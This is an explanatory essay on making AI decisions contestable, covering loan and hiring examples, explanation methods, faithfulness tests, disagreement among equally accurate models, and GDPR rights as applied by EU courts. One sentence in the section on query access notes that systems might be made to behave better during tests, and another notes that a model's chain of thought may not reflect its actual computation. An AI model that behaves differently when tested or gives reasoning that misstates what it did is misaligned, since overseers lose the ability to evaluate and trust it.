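# Designing AI explanations that users can contest

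## What it means to contest an AI system's answer

A decision or piece of reasoning is contestable if an affected person can challenge it with reasons and get it changed when the challenge succeeds. The idea comes from human institutions, where people appeal court judgments, exam grades and parking fines. Researchers and lawmakers now apply it to decisions that AI systems make or help make about loans, job interviews and suspected cheating in exams. Researchers call the person such a decision is about the "decision subject".

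People agree more on the purpose of contestability than on its definition. In 2019 the Australian government proposed it as one of eight principles for ethical AI and asked for comments. Lyons, Velloso and Miller (2021), in *Conceptualising Contestability*, analyzed the 65 submissions that discussed it. The submitters agreed that contestability should protect individuals and that it requires the same processes as contesting a human decision, but they had no shared view of what it was.

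Explanations matter because many AI systems are opaque, and a person challenging a decision often has only what someone chooses to tell them. Research on explainable AI has mostly focused on recourse, which is advice on how to get a different decision next time. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) point out in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* that recourse takes the present decision as correct. A person who contests a decision, however, suspects that it is wrong.

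### A refused loan

Leofante, Ayoobi and colleagues (2024), in *Contestable AI needs Computational Argumentation*, use a loan model small enough to read in full. It takes in two facts about each applicant, whether they have a job and whether they have had career breaks, and it has three rules:

1. An applicant who has a job and has had no career breaks counts as continuously employed.
2. An applicant who counts as continuously employed gets the loan.
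3. An applicant who does not count as continuously employed does not get the loan.

Now suppose an applicant has a job and has had one career break, for parental leave. The definition of continuous employment does not cover her, but it does not strictly exclude her either, because it gives only one way to qualify. If the model treats whatever its rules cannot establish as false, she does not count as continuously employed and the refusal rule applies. Logicians call this convention negation as failure, and Leofante and colleagues allow for it in a footnote. No rule in the model covers her reason for stopping work. The refusal therefore rests partly on a gap in the definition, which a good challenge will have to identify.

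Disputes like this are older than AI lending. The US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD, 2011) announced a settlement with the lender Cornerstone Mortgage Company over a claim by Elizabeth Budde, a mortgage applicant. She said the company had first refused her a mortgage even though she was on paid maternity leave and planned to return to work.

### The output, the reasoning and the rule

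The loan applicant can aim at three different things.

The applicant can dispute the output, here the refusal, without needing an explanation. The refusal is roughly a judgment that she should not have the money, and facts can show that judgment to be mistaken whatever produced it. Similarly, a student whom a detection system wrongly accuses of cheating can object that she did not cheat. But a challenger who does not know the reason for a decision has to guess which facts will count. The applicant might send proof of her savings, which the model does not use. Leofante and colleagues give a case where knowing the reason helps. An applicant learns that career breaks caused the refusal and responds with evidence that the employer encouraged those breaks for training.

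She can also dispute the reasoning that led to her refusal. She would challenge the step from "has had a career break" to "was not continuously employed", perhaps by showing that her contract continued throughout her leave. To see that step, she needs a local explanation, which concerns a single input and its output, and it has to show how the model got from one to the other.

The last target is the model's general rule, apart from any particular applicant. A regulator or a bank manager who reads the definition of continuous employment may notice that it doesn't allow for breaks of any kind. The bank's own risk officer might also object to the approval rule, because it grants loans based on employment history alone, without considering income or debts. These challenges need a global explanation, which covers how the system treats all inputs. *Two Means to an End Goal* (2025) notes that policy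 texts calling for explanations often don't specify whether they should be local or global.

Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, would not count the general rule as a target, because they reserve "contestability" for individual decisions. They treat whether an institution should use a model at all as a question of justification, which they leave to experts because it takes statistical skill and concerns the whole population. That division makes sense for a model's overall error rate, but it is harder to maintain in the loan case. An applicant who says that parental leave should not interrupt continuous employment is challenging the general rule by contesting her own refusal.

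The applicant can also contest the input. Leofante and colleagues set this case aside as trivial because if the bank has recorded a career break that never happened, it can correct the entry and run the model again without altering the model. Such an error may still be the applicant's best ground for contesting the decision.

### Kinds of explanation, and whether they are true of the model

Explanation methods differ in what they show the reader. Feature attribution scores each input feature by how much it contributed to the output. Two widely used methods, LIME and SHAP, calculate these scores by fitting a simple model that approximates the complicated one around the case in question. If we compare our applicant with an approved one who also has a job, feature attribution assigns the whole difference in output to the career break.

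A counterfactual explanation names a change to the input that would have changed the output. Toni's (2024) talk *Interactive Explanations for Contestable AI* gives an example for a mortgage version of the same case: "Had you taken no career break the mortgage would have been granted." An algorithm usually generates these explanations by searching for the application most similar to the real one that gets the other answer. Several counterfactuals can be true of one decision, so someone has to choose which to send.

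A rule-based explanation shows the conditions the model applied. For our applicant, it would contain the definition of continuous employment and the refusal rule, both filled in with her details.

A language model's chain of thought, the reasoning text it writes before or alongside its answer, looks like a fuller explanation. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of asking a model for the perimeter of a right triangle whose shorter sides are 5 and 12 cm. In a typical response, the model notes that the third side is missing, uses Pythagoras's theorem to calculate it as 13 cm, and adds the three sides to get 30 cm. A reader can check every line, but the lines may not describe the computation that produced the answer.

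That last worry applies to every kind of explanation. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation represents what the model did. It differs from plausibility because, as *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) stresses, a fluent and persuasive explanation can miss what influenced the output. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) proposes testing whether an explanation helps an observer predict what the model will do on related inputs. The three loan rules pass this test easily. Two yes-or-no facts define four kinds of applicant, and anyone who has read the rules knows that only employed applicants without career breaks get the loan. But someone who has only heard that career breaks count against applicants cannot predict the decision for an unemployed person who never had one.

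Faithfulness is also less of a single standard than it sounds. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) shows that established tests can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. Two of those tests, sufficiency and comprehensiveness, start from the features that an explanation identifies as important. Both measure how far *s* falls, where *s* is the model's score in favor of the output, here 1 for a refusal and 0 for an approval. Sufficiency keeps only the identified features, so a small fall is good, while comprehensiveness removes them, so a large fall is good.

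Suppose a model refuses a loan to an unemployed applicant with a career break, and the explanation is "career break". If only the break is kept, the model still refuses, so the fall is 1 − 1 = 0, a perfect result for sufficiency. If the break is removed, the model still refuses because the applicant has no job. The fall is again 0, which is the worst result for comprehensiveness. Both results are right, because the break was enough for the refusal but the refusal did not depend on it. An applicant who gets the break removed from her record will still be refused the loan. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that people have to choose a test according to what the explanation is for. Someone preparing a challenge will usually care about whether the decision depended on the factor cited.

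### Why "career break" is not enough

In practice, refused borrowers often get little more than a list of features. In the United States, a lender that turns down a credit application has to give its principal reasons, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, publishes sample notices in *Appendix C to Part 1002*. One is a checklist with entries such as "Length of employment" and "Temporary or irregular employment". The lender need not describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so it may write "length of residence" instead of the more informative "too short a period of residence".

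Three lenders could send our applicant the same accurate notice, citing "career break", while applying different rules. One refuses anyone who has had a career break, another refuses only people whose break was unpaid, and the third refuses only people whose break ended within the past year. A counterfactual would not distinguish these rules either, since each lender would have approved her without the break. But she needs a different reply to each. She should argue for a parental leave exception to the first rule. Her payslips may be enough to answer the second, and her reply to the third depends on when her break ended. She can tell from the notice which fact counted against her, but she has to guess how the lender used it. If she knows the rule, she can see which fact would show that it doesn't apply to her, or why it is unfair.

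In a real dispute over maternity leave, a mortgage insurer put its rule in writing. HUD's 2011 charge against MGIC quoted a company email about a borrower on leave: "we cannot proceed until borrower is back to work full-time". A reader can object to that condition, which a tick beside "Temporary or irregular employment" would have concealed.

A list of reasons can also fail by leaving out the item most worth disputing. Shanklin and colleagues construct a case in which a short credit history and heavy use of available credit together add 4 points to an applicant's risk score, but neither adds anything alone. Missed payments independently add 3 points, and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. An attribution method that Wells Fargo researchers proposed for refusal notices splits the 4 points evenly, giving 2 each to credit history and credit use. A notice with room for two reasons will therefore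 list missed payments and inquiries. Yet correcting either credit history or credit use would remove all 4 points, more than correcting either reason on the notice. If the figure for credit use is wrong, the applicant has no reason to check it.

Still, a list is more useful for some features than for others. Huang and Grote observe that "if you had been white, you would have been offered an interview" may be enough by itself to support a challenge, because the employer may not use race. A career break is an ordinary thing for a lender to ask about, and it becomes objectionable only through its link to parental leave, which the applicant has to point out herself.

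Writing an explanation as rules also doesn't guarantee that the applicant can use it to contest the decision. If the bank's model is a neural network and the three rules are a simplified summary of it, she may successfully dispute a definition that played no part in her refusal.

### Four questions for any method

Seeing the rule behind an AI system's answer is only the first step in contesting it. Leofante and colleagues set out four requirements. The system must be able to explain its output or reasoning. The challenger must offer grounds, which are reasons or evidence that something is wrong. The two sides must be able to interact, and the system must be capable of redress, a change that follows a successful challenge. We can turn these requirements into questions about any method of explanation: what can be challenged, on what grounds, who must answer, and what changes if the challenge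 succeeds?

The difference between the list and the rule affects what the applicant can attack. Her ground for contesting the decision might be a letter from her employer saying that her contract continued during the leave, together with the argument that a continuing contract is continuous employment. How strong that ground must be is a separate question. Huang and Grote's definition of contestability covers roughly this much, requiring information that a person can use as a basis for demanding that a decision be revoked. The definition is useful for judging explanations, but under it a decision would be contestable even if nobody ever opened the applicant's letter.

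When a user challenges an AI system's answer, someone must be responsible for ensuring a reply, whether it comes from a person or from the system itself. In Toni's mortgage example, the applicant hears the counterfactual, replies that her breaks were maternity leaves, and asks whether the system is biased. Most explanation methods cannot respond to her because they produce one output and stop. Lyons and colleagues hold that contestability requires a way to lodge a challenge and a process for reviewing it, in addition to an explanation. They cite a survey of 519 social media users about content moderation, in which 230 had appealed against a decision. Many of those who appealed had difficulties. Platforms often gave no instructions on how to begin, and some users complained that they never got a response.

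Contesting an answer may change one decision or the rule behind it. For the loan model, Leofante and colleagues suggest rewriting the definition of continuous employment to allow exceptions for training and parental leave. This is easy when the rules are written out, but a model trained on data has no such rule to edit, so redress may mean training it further. Dejl, Williams and Toni (2026), in *Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs*, distinguish local contestation, which corrects a single case, from global contestation, which corrects the shared logic and so affects later cases as well. They point out that a system that allows only local contestation is liable to repeat its mistake.

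The mortgage settlements both compensated borrowers and changed the lenders' policies. Cornerstone agreed to pay Budde $15,000 and set up a $750,000 fund for other borrowers, and it adopted a new policy for applicants on parental leave. Three years later, Wells Fargo settled similar allegations by agreeing to divide $165,000 among six families, create a fund of at least $3.5 million for others, and adopt new underwriting guidelines for people on temporary leave (HUD, 2014). The payments went to people the old practice had allegedly harmed, so only the new guidelines could help a woman who applied the following year and had never heard of the complaint.

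## What counts as a ground for overturning a decision

A borrower who contests a bank's refusal may have a reason good enough to make the bank review her case but not good enough to make it grant the loan. One paper from 2026 is about what should start a review and another is about what should reverse a decision, which is why they seem to disagree about whether common explanations help people contest decisions.

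Huang and Grote distinguish contesting a decision from recourse and from justifying the use of a model at all. A rejected job applicant has recourse if she learns that one more internship would have got her an interview. She can do the internship and apply again, but the original rejection stands.

Developers and institutions have to justify a model by showing that it is reliable enough to use, while a person contesting a decision has to find the error herself, and the institution may prefer that she doesn't. She also needs different facts from someone seeking recourse. Advice on getting a better decision next time has to name something a person can change, like her savings, but good grounds for contesting often involve things she can't change, like her race or age. Huang and Grote conclude that we can't expect a single counterfactual to serve both purposes.

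### Enough for a review, enough for a reversal

Huang and Grote distinguish between evidence that is enough to start a review (the triggering standard) and evidence that is enough to reverse the decision (the overturn standard). They adopt the triggering standard for their own account, so evidence counts if it shows a serious possibility of error.

Freiesleben and colleagues use the decision maker's own aims to judge what should make it reverse a decision. A bank, for example, wants to lend to people who will repay, and it accepts some risk of misjudging them. Most disputes never reach a court, so a challenger does best to show the bank that it has failed to meet its own standards.

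This approach leaves out complaints about the standards themselves. The applicant whose parental leave counted as a career break could argue that people who take parental leave repay as often as anyone else. She would then be saying that the bank misjudged her risk, which is the kind of challenge Freiesleben and colleagues study. They set aside ethical challenges, such as an argument that the bank should ignore her leave even if it did predict missed payments.

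A bank can't observe in advance whether an applicant will repay. It has her features, *x*, and should grant the loan if *p(x)*, the true probability that someone with those features repays, is above its chosen threshold *τ*. But it doesn't know *p(x)* either, so it relies on a model's estimate. Freiesleben and colleagues sort the possible errors into four levels, listed here from the strongest ground for overturning a decision to the weakest, for a bank with a threshold of 50%.

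| Level | What is wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Normative contestability | The decision doesn't fit the fact the bank cares about | The bank refuses someone who would have repaid |
| Epistemic contestability | The decision doesn't fit what the applicant's true features warrant | The bank refuses someone although 60% of people with her features repay |
| "Somewhere" contestability | The model makes a wrong decision about someone with similar features | The bank lends to a near-identical applicant whose chance of repaying is 30% |
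| "Somewhere" inaccuracy | The model's estimate is off for someone with similar features | The model estimates 20% for a near-identical applicant whose chance is 30%, and rightly refuses him |

A loan refusal can be epistemically right, in that the evidence supports it, and still be normatively wrong. Suppose a bank's policy is to refuse applicants who are unlikely to repay, and 40% of people with an applicant's features repay. The bank follows its policy when it refuses all of them, including the 40% who would have repaid.

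The lower levels are weaker because they need not concern the applicant's own decision. If the bank's records are accurate, a wrong decision about her is also a wrong decision in her neighborhood, and any wrong decision involves a wrong estimate. But a decision in her neighborhood can be wrong when hers is right, and an estimate can be wrong without leading to a wrong decision.

### Errors next door

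Many researchers expect explanations to help people contest decisions. They reason that a loan applicant can compare the explanation with her own sense of how lending works and object when the two conflict. Freiesleben and colleagues test this idea on three explanation methods. They pair each method with a common intuition and assume, generously, that the intuition is correct.

Their test case can be restated as a loan decision. Suppose every applicant has a score from 0 to 100 that equals her percentage chance of repaying, and the bank wants to lend to people above 50. Its model has learned the wrong pattern. For scores up to 50, the model estimates the chance of repaying as twice the score. Above 50, the estimate falls from 100% by two percentage points for each extra point of score, so a score of 60 gets an estimate of 80% and a score of 100 gets 0%. The model approves everyone between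 25 and 75 and refuses everyone else.

Counterfactuals are associated with continuity, the idea that very similar people should get the same decision. A bank refuses an applicant with a score of 20, whose estimated chance of repaying is 40%. She learns that she would have got the loan with a score of 26, and she objects that six points shouldn't matter so much. She is right that the model made a mistake, but the mistake is approving applicants who score 26, whose actual chance of repaying is only 26%. Correcting it would deny them loans without getting her one.

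LIME, which gives each feature a weight, is paired with monotonicity, the idea that an improvement, such as a higher income, should never hurt an applicant. At a score of 60, LIME gives the score a negative weight because the model's estimate falls as the score rises. The estimates are badly off (90% at a score of 55, for example), yet the model correctly approves everyone between 50 and 70. The same can happen to a refused applicant. If a model estimates 30% at a score of 20 and 25% at a score of 22, its estimate moves in the wrong direction, but it is right to refuse both people.

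The third method, Anchors, finds conditions under which the model almost always gives the same answer for cases near the one being explained. It matches the intuition that some facts are sufficient reasons for a decision. For an approved applicant with a score of 55, the Anchor might be "score between 25 and 75". Someone who believes that a score below 50 is sufficient reason for a refusal will see a conflict. The model does wrongly approve people with scores such as 49, but the applicant at 55 still deserves her loan.

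The result for Anchors is narrower than it looks, because the applicant in that example falls outside the rule about scores below 50. Suppose instead that anyone whose savings exceed the loan should get it, and that the bank refuses such an applicant. If the rule has no exceptions, the refusal is wrong, and she can show this without an Anchor. But she would struggle to prove that the rule has no exceptions. Freiesleben and colleagues note that many people think a very high salary is enough for a loan, although large debts can outweigh it.

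The other intuitions also have exceptions. A bank may lend to an 18-year-old and refuse an otherwise identical 17-year-old, and someone with an exceptionally high income can be irregularly self-employed. An applicant who notices a conflict between the model and her intuition therefore has to show that the intuition holds in this case before she can conclude that the model is wrong about anyone, let alone her.

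### When equally good models disagree

Freiesleben and colleagues propose three other kinds of evidence that bear on the decision itself. The first is disagreement between models. Modelers make some choices arbitrarily, such as the random seed used in training, and different choices produce different models that do about equally well on test data. Researchers call such a collection a Rashomon set, after the film in which several people give incompatible accounts of the same crime. Freiesleben and colleagues argue that an applicant has grounds to contest the bank's decision if the models disagree about her and the bank has no reason to prefer one of them.

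Suppose the bank trains 100 equally good models, and 70 reject her loan application while 30 approve it. The 70 are wrong if her features warrant the loan, and the 30 are wrong if they don't. Either way, at least 30 models are wrong about her, so a model drawn at random from the 100 has at least a 30% chance of being wrong. In general, the chance of error is at least the share of models in the minority.

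The probability that the bank's refusal is wrong depends not only on the 70 to 30 split, but also on how likely the applicant was to deserve the loan in the first place and how reliable the models are for people like her. The split alone therefore doesn't show that the refusal has at least a 30% chance of being wrong. The bank has already drawn one of the 70 models that reject her application, and if her features don't warrant the loan, only the other 30 are mistaken. The same argument would also assign at least a 30% chance of error to the decision for an applicant with the same split who got the loan. If models are usually right, the 70 to 30 majority may even support the refusal, although models trained on the same data can share the same mistakes.

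The split does show that her refusal depended on a choice the bank can't defend. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) cites earlier work that calls this a "crisis of justifiability". But according to *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025), which concerns medical models, Creel and Hellman hold that an isolated arbitrary decision isn't inherently a moral problem unless some other right requires consistency. The paper favors passing unstable cases to a human, which makes disagreement between models a reason for review.

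An applicant can't see such a split unless the bank looks for it and tells her. The number of models the bank trains also matters, because small samples tend to understate the disagreement. If the true split is 70 to 30, two randomly drawn models disagree 42% of the time, which gives an estimated minority share of 50%. The rest of the time they agree, and the estimate is zero. The average estimate is therefore 21%, well below the true 30%.

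In practice, equally good models may disagree less than theory allows. In *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, Singh and Castillo (2026) studied RisCanvi, a tool that prisons in Catalonia have used since 2009 to assess the risk that people will reoffend. They built new models from records of about 17,500 releases and found that similarly accurate models agreed much more often than the theory guarantees in the worst case. They suggest giving each person the lowest of the models' risk scores when the models disagree. A bank with a similar policy would lend to our applicant, but also to someone who qualifies under only one of 100 models, so it would need to decide how many models to consult.

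Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein (2022), in *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts*, argue that when two models disagree widely, at least one of them can be improved. Their method looks for a large group of people for whom one model consistently predicts higher values than the other, then checks the group's actual outcomes. Say model A gave 1,000 past borrowers an average repayment chance of 40%, model B gave them 60%, and 58% of them repaid. Model A's predictions for the group were clearly too low. Raising them by 18 percentage points makes the model more accurate, and the modelers can then look for another group. Roth and colleagues prove that this process soon ends with two models that agree about almost everyone. The improved models may be of a different type from the originals, which is why researchers who stick to one type keep finding Rashomon sets.

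Behzad, Casacuberta and colleagues (2025), in *Reconciling Predictive Multiplicity in Practice*, tried the method on five datasets, including a set of German credit records, and found that the paired models ended up making almost identical predictions. Lenders face an extra difficulty because they don't learn whether the people they refused would have repaid. The method also guarantees only that the models will agree about almost everyone, not that they will be right, and they may still disagree about a few people. Roth and colleagues imagine one of these people, Kasey, who gets little comfort from hearing that the models agree about 99% of other people. They suggest that because there are so few people like Kasey, an institution can send their cases to experts or give them the benefit of the doubt.

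### Wrong records and overlooked evidence

An error in the bank's records can be a much stronger ground. Huang and Grote describe Aisha, whose mortgage application fails because an automated system finds her debts too high for her income. Suppose the bank limits debt payments to 43% of income and has recorded monthly payments of $2,400 against her income of $5,000, which is 48%. If Aisha can prove that she has already paid off a $500-a-month loan included in that total, the bank can correct the figure to 38% and run its model again.

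If the model now approves Aisha, the bank has little basis for upholding its refusal. Freiesleben and colleagues point out that it would have to deny the reliability of the model it used to refuse her. To make this argument, Aisha needs to see what the bank has recorded about her. What-if access, the ability to enter different values and see the model's result, also helps because it lets her find out which errors change the outcome.

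Counterfactual explanations were originally proposed partly to help people find errors. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, observed that a person may have to check tens of thousands of items if she doesn't know which of them influenced a decision. If she learns that a low income led to her refusal, she can check the income figure directly. She doesn't need to understand how the model works, and the company doesn't have to reveal it.

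Huang and Grote reply that this works only if Aisha gets the right counterfactual. Her application might also have succeeded with a larger deposit, and hearing that wouldn't lead her to the mistake. They think the bank should instead show her the record and ask whether it is correct. That is better for catching errors in a short record, but if the record had thousands of entries, she would still want to know where to look first.

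A bank's records can also be accurate but leave out something important. Freiesleben and colleagues call such missing information overruling evidence. A student accused of cheating might produce early drafts and handwritten notes that no detection software had analyzed. In the parental leave case, the evidence is the employer's letter about the applicant's contract.

Some invented figures show why a bank should care about the letter. Imagine 100 applicants who have jobs and have had career breaks, of whom 45 would repay. If the bank knows nothing else about them, it should refuse them all, and it will be wrong about 45. Now suppose 20 of them have letters like our applicant's, and 16 of those 20 would repay. If the bank lends to the 20 and refuses the other 80, it will be wrong about 33 people, because it will lend to 4 who won't repay and refuse 29 who would have.

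Freiesleben and colleagues prove a general version of this. If a decision maker uses the best possible model for whatever information it has, then considering more evidence never increases the expected number of wrong decisions. This is a result about averages, and 4 of the 20 people with letters would still fail to repay. But the bank already lends on the basis of averages, so it would be inconsistent to reject the letter for not offering certainty.

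But the bank usually won't know that 80% of people with such letters repay. Its model doesn't take the letter as an input, and the bank may never have collected the figures. The applicant has to persuade the bank that the letter raises her chances of repaying enough to justify a loan, and the two sides will probably end up negotiating. Freiesleben and colleagues say the bank should be most willing to listen when its model performs poorly or is uncertain about her.

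A counterfactual can help a person work out which extra evidence to offer. Huang and Grote imagine a hospital model that predicts a high risk of chronic fatigue for Yaojun, a vegan, but would not have done so if he ate meat. The prediction makes sense for most vegans, who may lack iron, but Yaojun has thalassemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave him with too much iron. Once he learns from the counterfactual that his diet drove the prediction, he can contest it on the ground that his diagnosis makes him an exception to the usual pattern. To make that connection, he needs to know a good deal about iron, anemia and thalassemia.

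### Features that nobody should use

Counterfactuals are most powerful when they involve a feature that the decision maker is not allowed to use. Huang and Grote give the example of Kenji, who would have got a job if he had had one more year of experience, and would also have got it if he were white. An algorithm that looks for the smallest change might report only the year of experience. They argue that Kenji should still be able to rely on the counterfactual about race, provided the effect is robust enough to justify a review.

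The results about errors don't weaken Kenji's case, because they concern whether a decision matches a person's true prospects. Even if the employer's model predicted his performance accurately, he could still object that his race changed the decision.

A job applicant in the United States ran a test like this herself. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, a woman over 55 applied to teach English for iTutorGroup, and its software automatically rejected her. HR Dive reports that she applied again about a day later, changing only her date of birth to a more recent one, and the company offered her an interview. The different result was hard to explain by anything except age. She complained to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal workplace discrimination law, and the agency sued. Claims Journal's *Tutoring Firm Settles EEOC’s First Bias Lawsuit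 Involving AI Software* (2023) reports that the company denied the allegations but agreed to pay $365,000 to more than 200 applicants.

In other cases, showing that a single change would have reversed the decision isn't enough to overturn it. Huang and Grote discuss Kyle Behm, who has bipolar disorder and lost out on low-skill service jobs after taking personality tests. He would have got interviews if he had scored better, but that alone wasn't sufficient grounds, because employers are allowed to use personality tests. He also had to show that his scores reflected his disorder and that the disorder didn't affect how well he could do the work. He had reports from past jobs to support his case, which another applicant with the same scores and the same counterfactual might not have.

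Discrimination can also depend on a combination of features. Suppose a hiring model favors white men and rejects a Black woman. Changing only her race or only her sex makes no difference, but changing both gets her an interview. To rule out discrimination, someone has to check every combination of features. With *n* yes-or-no features, there are 2ⁿ − 1 combinations, which is 3 for two features and 1,023 for ten.

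### Letting people ask their own questions

An institution that chooses the counterfactuals has a reason to leave out the damaging ones. It could tell Behm that he would have got the job with a PhD, which might be true but would be useless to him. Huang and Grote call this kind of selective disclosure "explanation hacking", a term they take from Sullivan and Kasirzadeh. Giving people the main reason for a decision doesn't solve the problem, because race can change the result without being the main reason.

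Huang and Grote propose letting people submit their own queries, so that Behm could test the effect of his personality scores and then of his race. He would get a limited number, since someone with unlimited queries might reconstruct the model or infer other people's private information. He might also fail to think of the right question, so they suggest case workers who know the law and the model to help people decide what to ask. They admit this would be expensive.

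Stewart (2026), in *Beyond Explanation*, develops a similar proposal in more detail. People would have 30 days after an unfavorable decision to request access, and could then make up to 50 queries to the same version of the model that judged them. In one example, a hiring system gives Maria, who is 58, a score of 0.42 when she needs 0.60. She changes her graduation year from 1991 to 2011, and the score rises to 0.71. This difference meets the triggering standard, so she has grounds for an appeal and the employer would have to justify it. She doesn't automatically get the job, because whoever hears the appeal decides whether to reverse the decision.

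Stewart estimates that 10 to 15 queries would cover the standard protected characteristics. That may be enough to test them one at a time, but testing combinations takes more. The 50-query allowance can cover every combination of five yes-or-no features, but not six, which would take 63 queries. Companies might also make their systems behave better during tests, so Stewart wants regulators to do unannounced checks.

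Stewart reviewed 168 legal cases about algorithmic decisions to show that access to evidence matters. Among the cases that had ended, challengers succeeded in 101 of the 109 where they had at least partial access to evidence about the system, and in 1 of the 11 where they had none. We can't infer much from this gap about what access would do for everyone else. Lawyers may avoid cases they can't prove, and challengers with strong cases may be more likely to get access, as Stewart acknowledges. The coding could also widen the gap, because Stewart counted challengers in borderline cases as having partial access if they could make specific, testable claims about the system, and people who can do that are already in a better position to win.

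### Where the two papers still disagree

Much of Huang and Grote's apparent conflict with Freiesleben and colleagues comes from their different standards. Freiesleben and colleagues show that counterfactuals that conflict with intuition don't justify a reversal, and Huang and Grote never say they do. Both want people to be able to see their records and test inputs they choose, and neither thinks a bank has done enough when it sends out one counterfactual of its choosing. Huang and Grote include discrimination, which Freiesleben and colleagues deliberately leave out of scope.

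Huang and Grote seem to disagree with Freiesleben and colleagues about how much a strange result near a person's case should count toward a review. Huang and Grote say that a flawed local pattern is itself evidence that the model may have misjudged the person. Freiesleben and colleagues accept that it could be a starting point but consider it a very weak signal, because most models make errors somewhere.

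One of their examples suggests that the answer depends on the model. They trained a decision tree on the German credit records and found that it refused one applicant a loan of 1,344 but would have approved him for 1,382. This alone might mean only that the tree was too generous at 1,382. But they had let the tree grow without limits, and it was right about only 68% of the people in the test data, while approving everyone would have been right for about 70%. The error rates they report imply that about 37 of the 70 people it refused in testing were good risks.

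Huang and Grote would treat a model's general track record as a matter of justification, but here it also bears on the individual case. If more than half of a model's refusals are mistaken, anyone it refuses has good reason to ask for a review. The applicant who needed to ask for 38 more has a better argument if he can also cite that error rate.

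## The legal right to contest and the explanation it requires

A borrower with a strong case for a review still needs someone at the bank to carry out the review. In the European Union, she may have a legal right to insist on one. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a privacy law that has applied since 2018, lets people contest certain automated decisions about them.

The article generally bans organizations from leaving a decision entirely to automated processing if it has legal effects for someone or affects them about as seriously. The GDPR's introductory recitals, which help courts interpret the law but are not binding on their own, give the example of an online credit application that is refused automatically. The ban doesn't apply if automating the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorizes it, or the person explicitly consents.

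Article 22(3) requires an organization that relies on the contract or consent exception to at least let the person obtain human intervention, express her point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorizes automated decisions must set out its own safeguards.

Suppose a bank relies on the contract exception and uses only a model's output to refuse the applicant who took parental leave. She can send in her employer's letter, dispute the refusal and ask for an employee to look at her case. But if an employee had weighed the model's output against the rest of her file before refusing her, the decision wouldn't be solely automated, and Article 22(3) wouldn't apply.

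EU lawmakers left most of the procedure open. A company normally has a month to tell the person what it has done about her request, and can extend this by two months. But the article doesn't specify what the reviewer has to look at, how strong the person's grounds must be, or whether she gets reasons if she loses. Freiesleben and colleagues quote the law professors Margot Kaminski and Jennifer Urban, who called the right "barely articulated" in 2021.

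Article 22 may change. The campaign group EDRi (2026) objected to a European Commission proposal that would move it away from being a prohibition with limited exceptions. According to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), a March 2026 compromise text among national governments appeared to drop this change.

### When a score counts as a decision

Many lenders buy credit scores from other companies, which makes it hard to say who made the lending decision. After a German bank refused someone a loan, the applicant asked SCHUFA, the country's best-known credit agency, how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA explained its method in outline but kept the weights secret. It also argued that it only supplied information and that the bank made the decision.

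The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, rejected that argument in December 2023 in the SCHUFA case (C-634/21). It held that an agency makes an automated decision when it produces a score on which a lender "draws strongly" in deciding whether to enter a contract. Otherwise, there would be a gap in applicants' legal protection, because the agency could deny having decided anything and the bank wouldn't know how the agency had arrived at the score.

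The Court left some doubt about how strongly a lender must rely on a score for the score itself to count as the decision. In the German case, a low score led to a refusal almost every time. It would be harder to show that the score was the decision if a bank often lent to people with low scores after talking to them.

### A phone contract for ten euros a month

In the second case, the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone company refused to give a customer, identified as CK, a contract costing €10 a month. Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit assessment company, had automatically rated her as not creditworthy enough.

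CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to give her meaningful information about the logic behind the assessment. The company went to court, claiming that it didn't have to tell her anything more because of a trade secret. It had already sent her a score and said it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". In October 2019, an Austrian federal court ruled that this information wasn't enough for CK to understand her score.

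The ruling became final, but Dun & Bradstreet didn't send her anything else. The City Council of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, refused to act because it thought the company had done its duty. CK sued again, and the Vienna Administrative Court had to work out exactly what the company owed her. It appointed an expert, who said that the minimum was:

- the personal data used to calculate her score, such as her date of birth and address
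- the mathematical formula
- the value she received for each factor
- the intervals within which different data receive the same value

Some invented numbers show why CK could learn so little from "equal weighting". Suppose her score was the average of one value for age and one for address, and she needed 50 to pass. She got 70 for age and 20 for address, which averaged 45. Knowing that the two counted equally wouldn't have let her work out that her address was the problem. The expert's list would have shown her the 20, and the intervals would have shown which addresses score the 30 she needed. If the company had an old address on file, she would have known that the error mattered.

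The expert also wanted Dun & Bradstreet to hand over a list of scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so that CK could check whether the company had described its method truthfully. The Vienna court had reason to doubt the description, because the information CK received suggested that her credit standing was very good, yet the assessment behind the refusal had found her unable to afford €10 a month.

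### What the Court said CK should get

The Vienna court asked the CJEU how much a company must disclose under Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR, which lets people ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision. In February 2025, the CJEU ruled that the provision gives people a genuine right to an explanation, mainly so that they can express a view on the decision and contest it. The judges wrote that the rights to express a view and contest the decision wouldn't fully protect people who couldn't first understand the reasons for it.

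The company therefore has to explain the procedure and principles it "actually applied" to the person's data to reach the result. The explanation must be concise, easy to understand and easy to access. The CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release about the judgment, adds that people should be able to understand which of their data the company used and how.

Sending CK the algorithm or a detailed description of every step would not meet this standard, because neither is concise or intelligible enough. A company also can't use the complexity of its system as an excuse for explaining nothing. The judges suggested that the Vienna court might accept an explanation of how far a change in CK's data would have changed the result. In the invented example, Dun & Bradstreet could tell her that she would have passed with an address worth 30.

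CK's right to check her data for errors comes from another part of Article 15, which gives people access to the data itself. She had been refused despite a good score, and the judges held that if the real assessment differed from the one the company had described to her, the company had to explain how it reached the real result.

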